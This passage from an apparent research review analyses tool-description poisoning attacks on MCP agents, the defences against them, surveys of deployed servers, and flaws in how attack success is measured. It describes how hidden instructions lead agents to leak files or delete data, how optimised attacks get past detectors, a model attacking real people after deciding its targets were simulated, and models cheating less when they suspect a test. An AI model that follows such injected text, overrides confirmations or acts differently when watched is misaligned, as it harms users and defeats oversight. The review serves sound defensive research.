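Developers can also train models to ignore hostile instructions. SecAlign, for example, trains a model to follow the user's instructions over any in untrusted text. *Subverting Tool Arguments* tested SecAlign models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and counted an attack as successful only if the five detectors also missed it. On the MCPTox cases, GRAFT succeeded against the SecAlign models 59.5% and 56.0% of the time, compared with 62.7% and 62.2% for ordinary Llama models of the same sizes. SecAlign may have helped so little because agents receive tool descriptions in the trusted part of the context.

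The researchers then trained Qwen3.8-27B on GRAFT's own attacks. Each training example paired the call that the attacker wanted with the correct call, and taught the model to prefer the correct one. On cases held back from training, the results were:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GRAFT, ASR | 84.4% | 37.8% |
| AttackMove, ASR | 68.9% | 28.9% |
| Template with an emphasis tag, ASR | 75.6% | 33.3% |
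| Template combining several tricks, ASR | 82.1% | 6.7% |
| Correct tool selection with no attack | 93.3% | 78.0% |
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 85.3% | 85.3% |

Training on one attack also protected the model against others. After the training, however, the model chose the wrong tool, or none, in 22% of ordinary cases, up from 6.7%. The general knowledge score did not show this problem.

Some of the added security may come from the same loss of ability, since a model that doesn't call a tool can't pass it a bad argument. A rough calculation suggests that this was a small part. If GRAFT's success rate had fallen only in proportion to correct tool selection, it would have been 84.4% × (78.0 ÷ 93.3), or about 71%, well above the measured 37.8%. The remaining gain might be worth losing one correct choice in six for an agent that makes payments, but probably not for one that looks up the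 weather.

### Which defences have faced adaptive attacks

*Subverting Tool Arguments* calls its training an "adaptive defence" because the researchers adapted it to a known attack. Few of these defences have been tested against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker adjusts to a known defence.

| Defence | Attack adapted to it in a test of hostile tools |
|---|---|
| Sandwich, MELON, Firewall and the stack of defences | None, as GRAFT's search ran without them |
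| Information-flow control in *A2M* | None reported |
| DRIFT and Progent | Text written to mislead the part that generates their rules |
| Tool-Guard | Five variants, all on GPT-4o-mini |
| MindGuard | None |
| TRUSTDESC | 15 rounds of misleading names in the tool's code |
| Label telling the agent to check the code | False approval in the agent's memory |
| Training on GRAFT's attacks | No new search against the trained model reported |

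When nobody has adapted an attack to the defence being tested, the measured success rate is best read as a minimum. GRAFT's 50.7% success rate against the full stack is high, and an attacker who could test descriptions against that stack might succeed more often.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that MindGuard would be hard to evade because a description can't influence the model without attracting its attention. The argument is plausible, but they acknowledge that it isn't a proof, and they did not test an attack designed to defeat the method.

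Tool-Guard has had the most varied testing, but the tests were easier than they look. Of the five adapted attacks, three added false reassurances aimed at its checks, and none of these succeeded. The other two used PAIR and TAP, general methods for refining prompts automatically. PAIR succeeded in 2.1% of tasks and TAP in none. Without Tool-Guard, the five attacks succeeded in only 6% to 15% of tasks, or at most 15 of 97, so there were few successful attacks for it to prevent. Testing with GPT-4o would have been harder, since even the ordinary attack succeeded against that model in 43.3% of tasks.

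The attacker's details were also easy to spot. The account number in the paper's example starts with "evil", and the argument check tells the model to look for attacker-like patterns. Shi, Wang and colleagues could repeat the test with realistic account numbers to measure how much this helped the defence.

The researchers expect Tool-Guard to remain effective because its checks don't read the poisoned description. One check does read the description of the tool being called, so this is true only when that tool is honest. In a separate test with GPT-4o-mini, the researchers also poisoned frequently used tools. The attack success rate without the defence rose to 19.6%, and they report that Tool-Guard kept it in the low single digits.

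Against TRUSTDESC, the adapted attack succeeded between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, with no steady rise over the 15 rounds. Ye and colleagues take the lack of a trend as a sign of resilience. If the hostile tool was competing with one equivalent tool, chance would give 50%, so the attacker gained about 17 percentage points in the best round. That would be a modest advantage, but an attacker needs only one good round and can publish the description it produced.

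## Surveys of deployed servers and reports of incidents

Laboratory success rates show what a hostile description can do once it reaches an agent, but not how often agents encounter one. Researchers have surveyed thousands of public MCP servers since 2025, but most of their figures do not measure hostile descriptions.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported tool poisoning in 5.5% of servers, but this is the share flagged by a scanner, and a flag is only a suspicion that a description is hostile. Other surveys count ordinary software flaws, which honest developers introduce by mistake. For example, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 40.55% of 7,973 live servers let anyone use their tools without credentials. An attacker may also abuse a server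 that works as intended. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) found that 27.2% of 1,360 servers had legitimate tools that could help an attacker steal data.

The two largest searches for hostile text found very little. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions, most of them demonstrations. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found none in the official MCP registry.

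| Survey | Where the servers came from | What the researchers inspected | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | Anthropic's list and GitHub, March 2025 | Tool descriptions from 73 servers | About 4 servers flagged by a scanner |
| Li and Gao | Six registries, June–July 2025 | Tool descriptions from four of the registries | 18 servers with suspicious descriptions |
| Zhao, Hou and colleagues | Public MCP platforms | 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers | 370 servers with tools an attacker could abuse |
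| Zhou and colleagues | Two search engines for internet-connected devices | Login requirements of 7,973 live servers | 3,233 servers with no authentication |
| *Exposed by Design* | Eleven sources, July 2026 | Behaviour and metadata of 414 live servers | 47 servers flagged under "tool poisoning" |
| Kraishan | Official registry, August 2026 | Source code of 14,353 servers | No servers flagged for tool poisoning |

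### Where the 5.5% figure comes from

Hasan and colleagues began with 1,899 code repositories for MCP servers and dropped those with fewer than ten GitHub stars, which left 583. They ran mcp-scan, the Invariant Labs scanner, on a random sample of 83. It worked on 60 servers at first and on 13 more after Invariant Labs fixed a fault in the scanner, for a total of 73.

The 5.5% corresponds to four servers out of 73, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5% to 13%. The results section calls these cases "potential tool poisoning" and doesn't describe the flagged text. The abstract leaves out the word "potential" and gives the percentage soon after mentioning 1,899 servers. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* later repeated the figure as a finding about all 1,899, which would imply roughly 104 poisoned servers.

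According to the same abstract, 7.2% of servers contain general vulnerabilities. This figure comes from a different tool, which examined the code of all 583 repositories and found flaws in 42. Half of the 42 had exposed credentials such as passwords or access keys. The 7.2% can't meaningfully be added to the 5.5%, because the 5.5% is based on text that a scanner flagged as suspicious, not on coding mistakes, and comes from a sample of a different size.

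In a small audit, AppSec Santa (2026), a security review site, scanned 433 tools on 33 servers and judged only six of the 27 resulting alerts to be genuine concerns. Those six may include problems other than hostile descriptions.

### Searches for hostile text

Li and Gao collected 67,057 registry entries, but they checked descriptions only in the four registries that link to code hosted elsewhere. Their program extracted tool descriptions from the code and looked for two signs of an attack: commands to ignore earlier instructions, and tags meant to draw the model's attention.

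It found 18 servers. After reading their descriptions, Li and Gao concluded that most were proofs of concept, including a deliberately vulnerable server for teaching security. Five others directed the agent to use another tool, apparently without bad intent. The description of one, an email tool, told the agent to mark messages as handled when it had finished with them. Li and Gao don't identify any of the 18 as a real attack.

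Li and Gao's percentages imply a denominator of 31,058 servers, although they call these items "tools" at one point. On that basis, about 0.06% of servers (18 of 31,058) had a suspicious description. Dividing by all 67,057 entries would understate the rate, because the program never checked many of them. Some registry entries also point to the same code, so the number of distinct servers is lower.

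Kraishan searched the official registry a year later and could download source code for 14,353 of its 21,643 servers. The scanner looked for overt attacks, such as descriptions that tell the model to hide an action from the user, and found none. Kraishan's 95% confidence interval puts the rate of such attacks at no more than 0.027%.

That limit is probably too low. The scanner extracted tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories it examined, so it could not have found hostile descriptions in the others. Counting only those 4,238 raises the upper limit to about 0.09%. Even this limit holds only if the scanner catches every hostile description. Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's alerts by hand, but none concerned tool poisoning, so the scanner's detection rate for such attacks is unknown. If it caught 44% of them, as Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner did with their scenarios,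 the limit would be about 0.2%.

These results still make 5.5% look much too high as an estimate of how common hostile descriptions are. At that rate, about 230 of the 4,238 repositories would have contained one, and Kraishan's scanner would have missed them all. The period and the choice of servers could explain part of the difference, but false alarms or harmless instructions more likely explain most of it.

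The searches by Li and Gao and by Kraishan were not designed to find descriptions that merely exaggerate how good a tool is, so they can't be used to estimate how common tool-selection attacks are. Overtly hostile instructions seem to be much rarer than the 1% assumed in the earlier scanner examples. If one description in 1,000 were hostile, fewer than 1% of the alerts from Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner would be correct.

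### Tests of live servers

Source code may differ from what a server sends to an agent, so *Exposed by Design* tested servers over the internet. The study confirmed 640 live servers and audited 414 of them. It lists 47 (11.4%) under "tool poisoning", by far the highest rate in any of these surveys.

That category combines several checks. One searches descriptions for known attack phrases, another tests whether an outsider can add a fake tool to the server's list, and a third requests the list twice to see whether it has changed without notice. The paper doesn't report how many of the 47 servers failed each check. Under its scoring rules, an attack phrase alone gets too few points to appear in the main output. If the published count follows those rules, many of the 47 may have been counted because their tool lists changed, which can happen for harmless reasons.

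The paper also gives no error rates for the checks. Its author manually verified 68 vulnerabilities and describes three in detail: a database flaw, a tool that could reach a private cloud address, and a server that inserted users' text into its own model's instructions. In all three, the server is the potential victim. With a hostile description, the server attacks its users, so the 11.4% is a poor estimate of how common such descriptions are.

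Zhou and colleagues also studied live servers, but only how they control access. They examined a random sample of the servers without authentication. Most were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records that a company had meant to keep internal. This flaw is serious but unrelated to whether the server's tool descriptions are honest.

### Honest servers that an attacker could use

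Zhao, Hou and colleagues studied attacks that combine several legitimate tools. For example, a user asks an agent to find posts about a conference, and one post contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them by reading a private file with one tool and emailing it to the attacker with another. The researchers found that 1,062 tools (8.7% of those examined) could play a part in such an attack. Reading files and sending email are normal functions, so the count doesn't imply that any developer acted badly.

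Zhao, Hou and colleagues focus on planted content partly because they consider attacks by malicious servers less realistic, since a user must first install or trust an unknown server. That requirement may be one reason surveys find so few hostile descriptions. An attacker who can read a user's files by posting on a public forum has less need to publish a server and wait for someone to install it.

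Attackers can sometimes take over a server that people already trust. Li and Gao found 212 registry entries that linked to deleted GitHub accounts whose names anyone could register again. Another 304 linked to account names that their owners had given up and an attacker could claim. They also found nine GitHub access tokens in published configuration examples. Five were still valid, and an attacker could have used them to change the owners' servers. In each case, an attacker could add hostile descriptions under a familiar name. Li and Gao don't report any actual takeovers.

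### What a survey misses

A survey can become outdated quickly. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 40.6% had changed their registry description or other details while keeping the same identifiers. Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day. For 370 servers (4.2%), the remote address moved to a different host, and users who had already installed the server received no notice. Kraishan expects most of these moves were routine, but the registry's records aren't enough to tell a routine move from a takeover.

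The registry also doesn't store tool descriptions, so its history can't show whether a developer replaced a harmless one with a hostile one. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked the registry for 89 days and found that 3.3% of servers changed their registry description, a summary of the server limited to 100 characters, within 30 days. This figure doesn't measure how often the tool descriptions that a model reads change.

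Live servers can also disappear before anyone can study them. In *Exposed by Design*, 193 of the 464 servers confirmed in one scan were gone three days later. That study excluded servers that run on users' own computers, and none of the surveys covers servers that companies keep on private networks. Kraishan's census also excludes the third of registered servers without available source code, which an attacker would have good reason to withhold to avoid inspection.

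A rate per server also differs from a rate per user. Half of the servers that Kraishan scanned had no stars on GitHub, so many of them probably have few users. A hostile server with 10,000 users could do more harm than a hundred hostile servers with none. Hasan and colleagues included only servers with at least ten stars, which makes their sample more relevant to ordinary users but would exclude a new malicious server.

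A registry survey doesn't show whether any agent obeyed a hostile description. The same text might work on only some models. To count actual attacks, researchers would need records of what agents did after reading the descriptions.

### Demonstrations and real incidents

The best-known case is Invariant Labs' demonstration of April 2025. According to Shaikh and Montaruli, hidden instructions in a tool description caused Claude Desktop and Cursor to leak data. Li and Gao illustrate the technique with a calculator tool whose description gets the agent to read a private file and include its contents in the tool's arguments. The calculator would still add the numbers correctly, so the user might not notice the attack. Security researchers set up these examples, which show that the attack was possible on widely used products but not that criminals were using it.

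Criminals have attacked users of these products by other means. Hasan and colleagues cite a May 2025 case in which three malicious software packages aimed at Cursor stole credentials from more than 4,200 users. The attack wasn't tool poisoning, because the harm came from the code in the packages.

None of the surveys reports a confirmed attack on a real user through a tool description. This is only weak evidence that such attacks haven't happened, because the researchers examined servers and did not look for victims. A victim might also not know the cause. If an agent sends a payment to the wrong account, the user may assume the model made a mistake and never read the description that led to it.

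### Why vendors rejected five reports

Shaikh and Montaruli reported weaknesses in how software handles MCP tools to four organisations before publishing their study. The organisations rejected all five reports.

| Software | Subject of the report | Reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Authenticity of data from MCP servers | The library should pass on information exactly as it receives it, and is the wrong place for validation |
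| LangChain | Input that bypasses checks against a tool's schema | The software works as intended |
| Microsoft's AutoGen | Changes to a tool's schema | The attacker must already control the server, and the documentation describes servers as trusted |
| MCP software development kit | Descriptions that change after approval | Protection comes from the host's review of tool calls, not from a notice that the attacker controls |
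| Haystack | Tool poisoning | The user has chosen to trust the server and should vet it like any other outside service |

Only the Haystack report was labelled as tool poisoning, so the table doesn't show five vendors dismissing the same attack. Haystack's developer, deepset, also agreed to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

Li and Gao received a similar response when they reported a problem to Cursor. When two servers offered tools with the same name, Cursor ran whichever came first in its list, even if the model had chosen the other. Cursor acknowledged the behaviour but classified it as a functional issue.

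The argument that servers are trusted by design has some merit. A local server runs on the user's computer, often with the user's own permissions, so an attacker who controls it may be able to read files directly, without tricking a model. Frameworks can't easily tell a hostile instruction from a helpful one. The developers of the MCP kit are also right that a malicious server's own notices offer no protection against it.

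The argument is weaker for remote servers. A remote weather service can't open files on the user's computer, but its description may persuade the agent to open them and send the contents to the service. Connecting to the service therefore exposes the user to attacks that its own code couldn't carry out. The user's reasons for trusting a server may also no longer hold if its owner changes the descriptions or loses control of the account.

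Reviewing tool calls helps only if people can see what they are approving. Li and Gao found in 2025 that three of the four applications they tested showed condensed summaries of tool calls by default. A user could see that an email had been sent but not that the agent had changed the recipient.

Frameworks could detect changes to a tool's description without judging whether it is hostile. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest storing a fingerprint of each tool's description and schema, then warning the user or blocking the tool if the fingerprint changes. This wouldn't stop a description that was hostile from the start, but it would reveal a later swap. The number of warnings might be tolerable. Bharti found that about 11.9% of registry entries changed in some way within 30 days. If tool definitions changed at a similar rate, a person with ten servers would see roughly one warning a month.

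## Errors found in the measurements

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on steps that readers rarely see. The hostile text has to reach the model, a program has to judge what the agent did, and the researchers have to decide what counts as one trial. Ahmed and Abbas (2026) audited their own MCP experiment in *Labels Are Not Endpoints* and found a mistake at each step.

### A grader that used the label

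The experiment tested whether hostile text about tools could make an agent leak an internal note. The tools ran locally. Some returned prepared data, such as a weather report or the note, and one saved outgoing messages to a mock outbox. Each task had three versions: one with honest tool descriptions, one with forwarding instructions in the descriptions, and one with similar instructions in a summary of the tools' capabilities.

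At first the result looked clear-cut, with attacks appearing only when the text was poisoned. But the grader could not have produced any other pattern. In the attack trials, it switched on a flag whenever the text was poisoned. After setting aside technical failures, it applied these rules in order:

1. If the flag is off, the result is harmless.
2. If the flag is on and the protected note reached the outbox, the result is a critical exploit.
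3. If the flag is on and the agent used at least two tools, the result is a successful attack.
4. If the flag is on and neither of these happened, the result is an attempted hijack.

An agent asked to look up the weather and send it to a colleague needs two tools to do so. If it did only that, the grader would record a successful attack when a tool description was poisoned and a harmless result when none was. The project's software tests didn't catch the mistake because one of them also counted any use of two tools with a poisoned description as an attack.

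### The label-swap test

Ahmed and Abbas propose a test that would have exposed the problem. The tester keeps the record of the agent's behaviour fixed, changes only the label, and requires the same verdict:

grade(behaviour, "poisoned") = grade(behaviour, "clean")

When they switched off the flag and changed nothing else, 31 recorded successes got a different verdict. They then wrote a new grader that has no access to the label and compares the calls that ran with the steps the user had authorised. It changed most of the old verdicts:

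| Old verdict | Requests | New verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack or attempted hijack | 70 | 58 ordinary completions, 10 invalid outputs, 1 failed task, 1 attempted hijack |
| Critical exploit | 4 | 3 confirmed leaks, 1 invalid output |

Only the 120 requests with poisoned text could have received the old verdicts in the table. The old grader recorded some kind of attack in 74 of them (62%), and the new one in four (3.3%). The mistake therefore raised the attack rate. It also fixed the rate for honest text at zero, which exaggerated the difference between poisoned and honest text.

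In the three confirmed leaks, the agent read the note as the task required, then sent its exact text to the outbox without authorisation. With honest text, the same model took only the authorised steps. In the fourth case, the agent sent a weather report to an outside reviewer. All four cases involved Qwen2.5-7B, the only one of the four small models tested that departed from the user's instructions. These cases show that the attack can work but are too few to give a useful success rate.

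Two people who didn't know the labels also graded the 96 requests with usable outputs. They agreed with each other every time and disagreed with the new grader on four. They considered one of the four, the weather report, a completed attack, so hiding the label from a grader doesn't settle what should count as an attack.

The label-swap test can miss a label that enters by another route. If one program turns the label into a variable and stores it as part of the agent's behaviour, swapping the label afterwards changes nothing. Ahmed and Abbas built an example of this, and their automated checker missed it.

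A grader can also pass the test and still be wrong. For example, Shaikh and Montaruli's grader would be wrong if an agent opened a planted file for an innocent reason.

### Attacks that never reached the model

Ahmed and Abbas had planned to use attack texts from AgentDojo, InjecAgent and a third benchmark, SkillInject. Their records listed 234 items from these sources, but none of the text reached the models. The planned defences were also missing. In each of 168 groups, the requests were supposed to have different defences but were identical.

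The measured attack success rate (ASR) is too low when the attack text is missing from the model's input, because the model has no hostile instructions to follow, and too high when the defence is missing, which makes the defence look useless. Researchers can catch both errors by storing a fingerprint of the intended text and comparing it with that of the text the model received.

An attack can also reach the model but have no chance to affect the result. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem in a study of faulty tools, not hostile ones. It altered tool outputs in simulated airline and retail tasks, for example so that a tool reported changing a flight booking when it hadn't. It tested an agent on a faulty task only if the agent had first completed the same task without the fault. It also checked that the altered fact mattered to the task and that the agent had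 a way to discover the error. The fault took effect in 1,189 of 1,191 runs.

Requiring agents to complete the task first would also improve tests of tool poisoning. Including tasks that a model can't do lowers its ASR and makes it look safer, which may explain DeepSeek-R1's low ASR in Shaikh and Montaruli's trials.

The timing of contrary evidence also affects how results should be interpreted. In 141 runs with a false confirmation, the agent relied on it in 101. Contrary evidence appeared before the agent first used the false information in only 17 of those 101 runs. It appeared only later in 27 and never in the other 57, so the 101 runs can't all be counted as cases where the agent ignored contrary evidence.

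A similar check would help in tests of descriptions that change after approval. If the new description arrives after the agent has written its call, it can't have influenced that call. Counting such a trial as a failed attack lowers the attack success rate (ASR).

### Runs, requests and tasks

Ahmed and Abbas's experiment had 10,200 runs, but only 180 were distinct. It used 15 tasks in three versions each, and gave the resulting 45 requests to four models. The remaining runs were repeats, which gave the same outputs because the models always chose the most likely next token.

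If half the runs had been successful attacks, the 95% confidence interval would extend about one percentage point either side of 50% with 10,200 independent trials, seven points with 180, and 23 points with 15. The number of tasks, 15, matters most for predicting how often the attack would work on new tasks.

Uneven repeats can bias the ASR, though extra repeats alone do not. Some requests ran 162 times and others only 11, so an average over all runs would give some requests about 15 times as much weight as others. The direction of the bias depends on which requests ran most often.

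Repeated runs are more informative when a model's output varies. *Subverting Tool Arguments* found that its optimised attack, GRAFT, succeeded in 88.0% of cases from MCPTox when the model always chose the most likely token. With random sampling, the average over three sets of runs was 83.6%. For another model or attack, random sampling could instead raise the success rate.

The number of tasks in that study was also small. It used 16 from MCP Security Bench, 18 from MCP-SafetyBench and 75 from MCPTox, or 109 in total. The table shows GRAFT's results against Qwen3.8-27B with no defence:

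| Source of the tasks | Successful attacks | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Security Bench | 15 of 16 | 93.8% | 72–99% |
| MCP-SafetyBench | 18 of 18 | 100% | 82–100% |
| MCPTox | 66 of 75 | 88.0% | 79–94% |

These are Wilson intervals, which suit small samples and rates near 0% or 100%. For an observed rate p in n trials, the limits are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

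For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With 15 successes in 16 trials, p is 0.9375 and the calculation becomes:

(1.0576 ± 0.1688) ÷ 1.2401 = 0.717 and 0.989

The true rate could therefore plausibly be between about 72% and 99%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would give 82% to 106%, which includes impossible rates above 100%.

GRAFT's average success rate on MCP Security Bench was 95.3% across eight models, equivalent to 122 successes in 128 trials. Treating those trials as independent would give an interval of 90% to 98%. That interval is too narrow for predicting success on new tasks, because all eight models were tested on the same 16 tasks, which come from only five servers.

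He and colleagues resample whole groups of related trials instead of single runs. In one condition with Claude Sonnet 5, contrary evidence arrived in time in 10 of 19 runs, which came from 11 groups. Their method gave an interval of 20% to 75%, while a Wilson interval that treated the runs as independent would be 32% to 73%.

Small samples also make it hard to rank attacks. After the researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B to resist GRAFT, GRAFT succeeded 37.8% of the time and a template with an emphasis tag 33.3%. They conclude that GRAFT was still the most effective attack. The percentages fit 17 and 15 successes in 45 trials, with intervals of 25–52% and 21–48%, so a difference of two successes is too small to show which attack was more effective.

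The number of tasks also seems to vary within the study. On MCPTox, GRAFT's rates are consistent with the 75 selected tasks, but those of the template attacks are consistent with all 84 tasks in the original pool. The template that combines several tricks had a rate of 72.6%, or 61 of 84. On GRAFT's 75 tasks, that template's rate could have been anywhere from 69% to 81%. GRAFT's 88.0% would still be higher, but by an uncertain amount.

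The researchers also wrote three test requests for each task, or 327 in all, but the main results are consistent with only one verdict per task. They don't explain how they combined the three outcomes. If they counted a task as a success when any one of its requests succeeded, the reported rates would be higher than the rates for single requests.

### Language models as graders

Researchers often use a language model to grade free text, where exact rules are hard to write. Such graders can err in either direction, but in several tests they counted too many attacks as successful. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, measured a higher attack success rate with a language-model judge than with rule-based checks.

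*PISmith* (2026), which trains a model to write prompt injections, compared GPT-4o-mini's verdicts with those of two people on 200 cases. They agreed on 196, and in the other four GPT-4o-mini counted an attack as successful when the people thought it was ambiguous or only partly successful. It therefore overstated the attack success rate in this sample by two percentage points. The paper describes 2% as an upper bound on the judge's false-positive rate, but that rate should be a share of the failed attacks, not all 200 cases. If half the attacks failed, it would be 4%.

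*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) found that language-model graders often mistook a legitimate "yes" or "no" for a sign of an attack, which raised the ASR. Simple text searches could also raise it by finding a word from the attack in an honest answer, so the paper used stricter whole-word matching instead.

A grader's total can be right even when many of its verdicts are wrong. A study by He and colleagues tested AgentRx, a system that uses a language model to diagnose agents' failures, on 120 runs. Human reviewers judged that the agent had relied on false information in 88 of them. The published rates imply that AgentRx also reported 88, but it missed 16 of the real cases and wrongly included 16 others. It found at least 90% of the real cases when contrary evidence appeared and only 9% when none did, so a comparison of those two conditions based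 on its verdicts would have been badly wrong.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on four benchmarks and found none reliable on all of them. In preliminary tests, changes in formatting, wording or length affected the judges' accuracy. The direction of the bias is unknown in advance and may differ between models that write in different styles.

Agreement between two judges can be weak evidence that their verdicts are accurate. In one condition of *ASPI* (2026), two judges agreed perfectly, but almost no attacks had succeeded, so there was little to disagree about. Giving the judge a narrower task is safer. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a program first extracts the relevant text, such as the body of an email. The judge then answers one yes-or-no question about that text three times, and the majority answer is used.

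### Discarded trials, changing models and familiar attacks

In Ahmed and Abbas's corrected results, 84 of the 180 requests had invalid outputs, including all 45 sent to Mistral-7B. The researchers blame an incompatibility somewhere between that model and the test software, so Mistral-7B's invalid outputs aren't evidence that it is safe.

Among tasks with at least three capabilities, poisoned descriptions led to two leaks in 56 requests, or 3.6%. Leaving out the 26 invalid outputs raises the rate to 6.7%. Counting invalid outputs as resistance makes the ASR too low if a working agent would sometimes have followed the attack. *Beyond Instruction Override* similarly biases its results downward by counting an attack as failed if an essential check crashes.

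Leaving model versions undated has an unknown effect on the results, because an update could make a model either safer or easier to attack. Eight of the versions in Shaikh and Montaruli's study are undated. Ahmed and Abbas recorded the exact revision of each model, so other researchers can test the same versions.

Training on published attacks can lower the ASR on a benchmark more than it lowers the risk from stronger attacks. In *Subverting Tool Arguments*, for instance, the model trained on GRAFT's attacks resisted the template that combines several tricks far better than it resisted GRAFT itself. Testing the model with only that template would greatly underestimate its weakness. If developers have trained newer models on attacks like those in MCPTox, low ASRs on that benchmark could mislead in the same way.

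### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that this can make misbehaviour look more or less common than it is in real use.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of whether six OpenAI models respected warnings. The models respected warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test than in comparable real use. They mentioned being tested in 57–84% of test cases and 5–24% of real ones.

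The models' guesses about the test's purpose seemed to matter most. They respected the warnings in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed correctly, but in only 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting prompt injection, perhaps because they mistook the warnings for injected instructions. In a real test of tool poisoning, the same suspicion would probably help a model ignore the hostile description, which would lower the ASR.

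Suspicion of being tested could also raise the ASR if the model decides that nothing it does can cause real harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity test (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). When they recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. A model that thinks this way might follow a hostile description it would otherwise reject.

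The size of the effect also differs between models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark. With that line, cheating fell from 34% to 7% of runs for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. peralice calls the results tentative, and they concern cheating, not prompt injection.

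Knowing how often models suspect a test isn't enough to correct for how that suspicion changes their behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic found signs of test awareness shaping Claude Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, but gave little or no estimate of how its behaviour changed. A model may also suspect a test without writing that down, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. The size and direction of this bias in published rates of tool poisoning are unknown.

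## What remains unmeasured and a study that would measure it

Even if every published measurement were free of errors, eight questions about hostile tool descriptions would remain mostly unanswered:

- Which fuzzer finds the most hostile descriptions for the same budget?
- Which defence holds up best when equally strong attackers adapt to it?
- How often do agents take the unwanted action when every description is honest?
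- What happens when a description changes after the user has approved the tool?
- What happens in long sessions with many servers?
- How often do users who must approve calls stop an attack?
- How often do hostile descriptions cause harms other than data theft?
- How many attacks would succeed in real use, given how rare each kind is?

For each question, at least one recent study comes close to an answer.

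### Missing comparisons

No published study appears to give several fuzzers the same budget for finding hostile descriptions. The closest is Ananto and colleagues' comparison of ToFu with ToolFuzz, VIPER-MCP, Cisco's scanner, the code analyser CodeQL and Claude Sonnet 5 working as a code auditor. That comparison looked for bugs in tools, and each method reports results in its own unit. For instance, ToolFuzz counts failures an agent runs into, while CodeQL counts places in the code that might be unsafe. Costs are also hard to compare, because ToFu calls a language model only twice per tool, before fuzzing starts.

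Dai and colleagues compared three searches for tool-selection attacks, and *Subverting Tool Arguments* compared two for argument tampering. Both studies rank the descriptions that the searches ended with, which doesn't show how quickly each search reached them or how many different weaknesses it found.

*Subverting Tool Arguments* comes closest to a fair comparison of defences because it ran the same attacks against several of them, but it did not adapt the attacks to each defence. *MCP-DPT* compares 13 defences by which of 49 kinds of attack each one covers, but doesn't measure how often attacks succeed.

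Tests of defences usually include trials with no attack, which provide a baseline for utility. But few studies count how often an agent with honest tool descriptions takes the action that would count as a successful attack. Ahmed and Abbas did, but with only 15 tasks and four small models. Shaikh and Montaruli's much larger experiment had no trials without an attack.

### Conditions that few studies test

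Yang et al. and Zong et al. tested servers that turn malicious after approval, but mixed changes in a tool's description with changes in what it does. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) kept the description the same and changed only the tool's responses. Its defence sends test inputs to a tool and compares the answers with a trusted record. This cut the number of tasks affected by the altered tools from 15 of 16 to nine. The agent completed as many tasks with the defence as without it, so measuring utility alone would have missed the benefit. Nobody appears to have run the opposite experiment, in which only the description changes.

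Two other studies cover changing tools, but neither tests how a hostile change affects an agent. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) measures how well agents perform as MCP servers change. It also classifies the changes across versions of 515 servers, but these were ordinary updates. *Exposed by Design* requests each server's tool list twice, 30 seconds apart, and compares the tools' names and schemas. As described, that check would miss a change made only to a tool's main description.

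Long sessions have been studied even less. Shaikh and Montaruli gave each agent one request and two servers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that *A2M* covers neither long tasks nor different numbers of competing tools. Real agents may read far more text. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found an average of 14 tools per working server, so a user with ten servers might have about 140 descriptions in the model's context. A hostile description could have less effect among so many, or it could influence the use of many more tools.

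*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the best evidence on approval. In the study, 113 participants supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group wrote rules in advance to allow an action, forbid it or ask each time. In that group, 148 of the 245 excessive actions went ahead, and participants had approved 133 of those 148 themselves. A group that decided on each action separately let through about 40% of the excessive actions. The study did not include hostile tool descriptions. Excessive actions were also far more common than people would normally see, so participants may have been more alert than real users.

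Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, examined 41 open-source applications and developer kits that connect to MCP servers. By default, 32 of them, including 16 of the 25 applications, run ordinary tool calls without asking the user.

### Other harms and real-world risk

Yao and colleagues also provide good evidence about destructive actions. They asked agents to delete one note, and a tool's output contained an instruction to delete another. Four of five low-cost models deleted the extra note in 479 of 960 runs, and the fifth never did. In one version, the tool required a confirmation setting that the model could fill in itself. Models supplied the confirmation in 127 of the 169 cases where they attempted the deletion, even though the hostile text hadn't mentioned it. These attacks used tool outputs, so they don't show how often a hostile tool description would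 cause the same harm.

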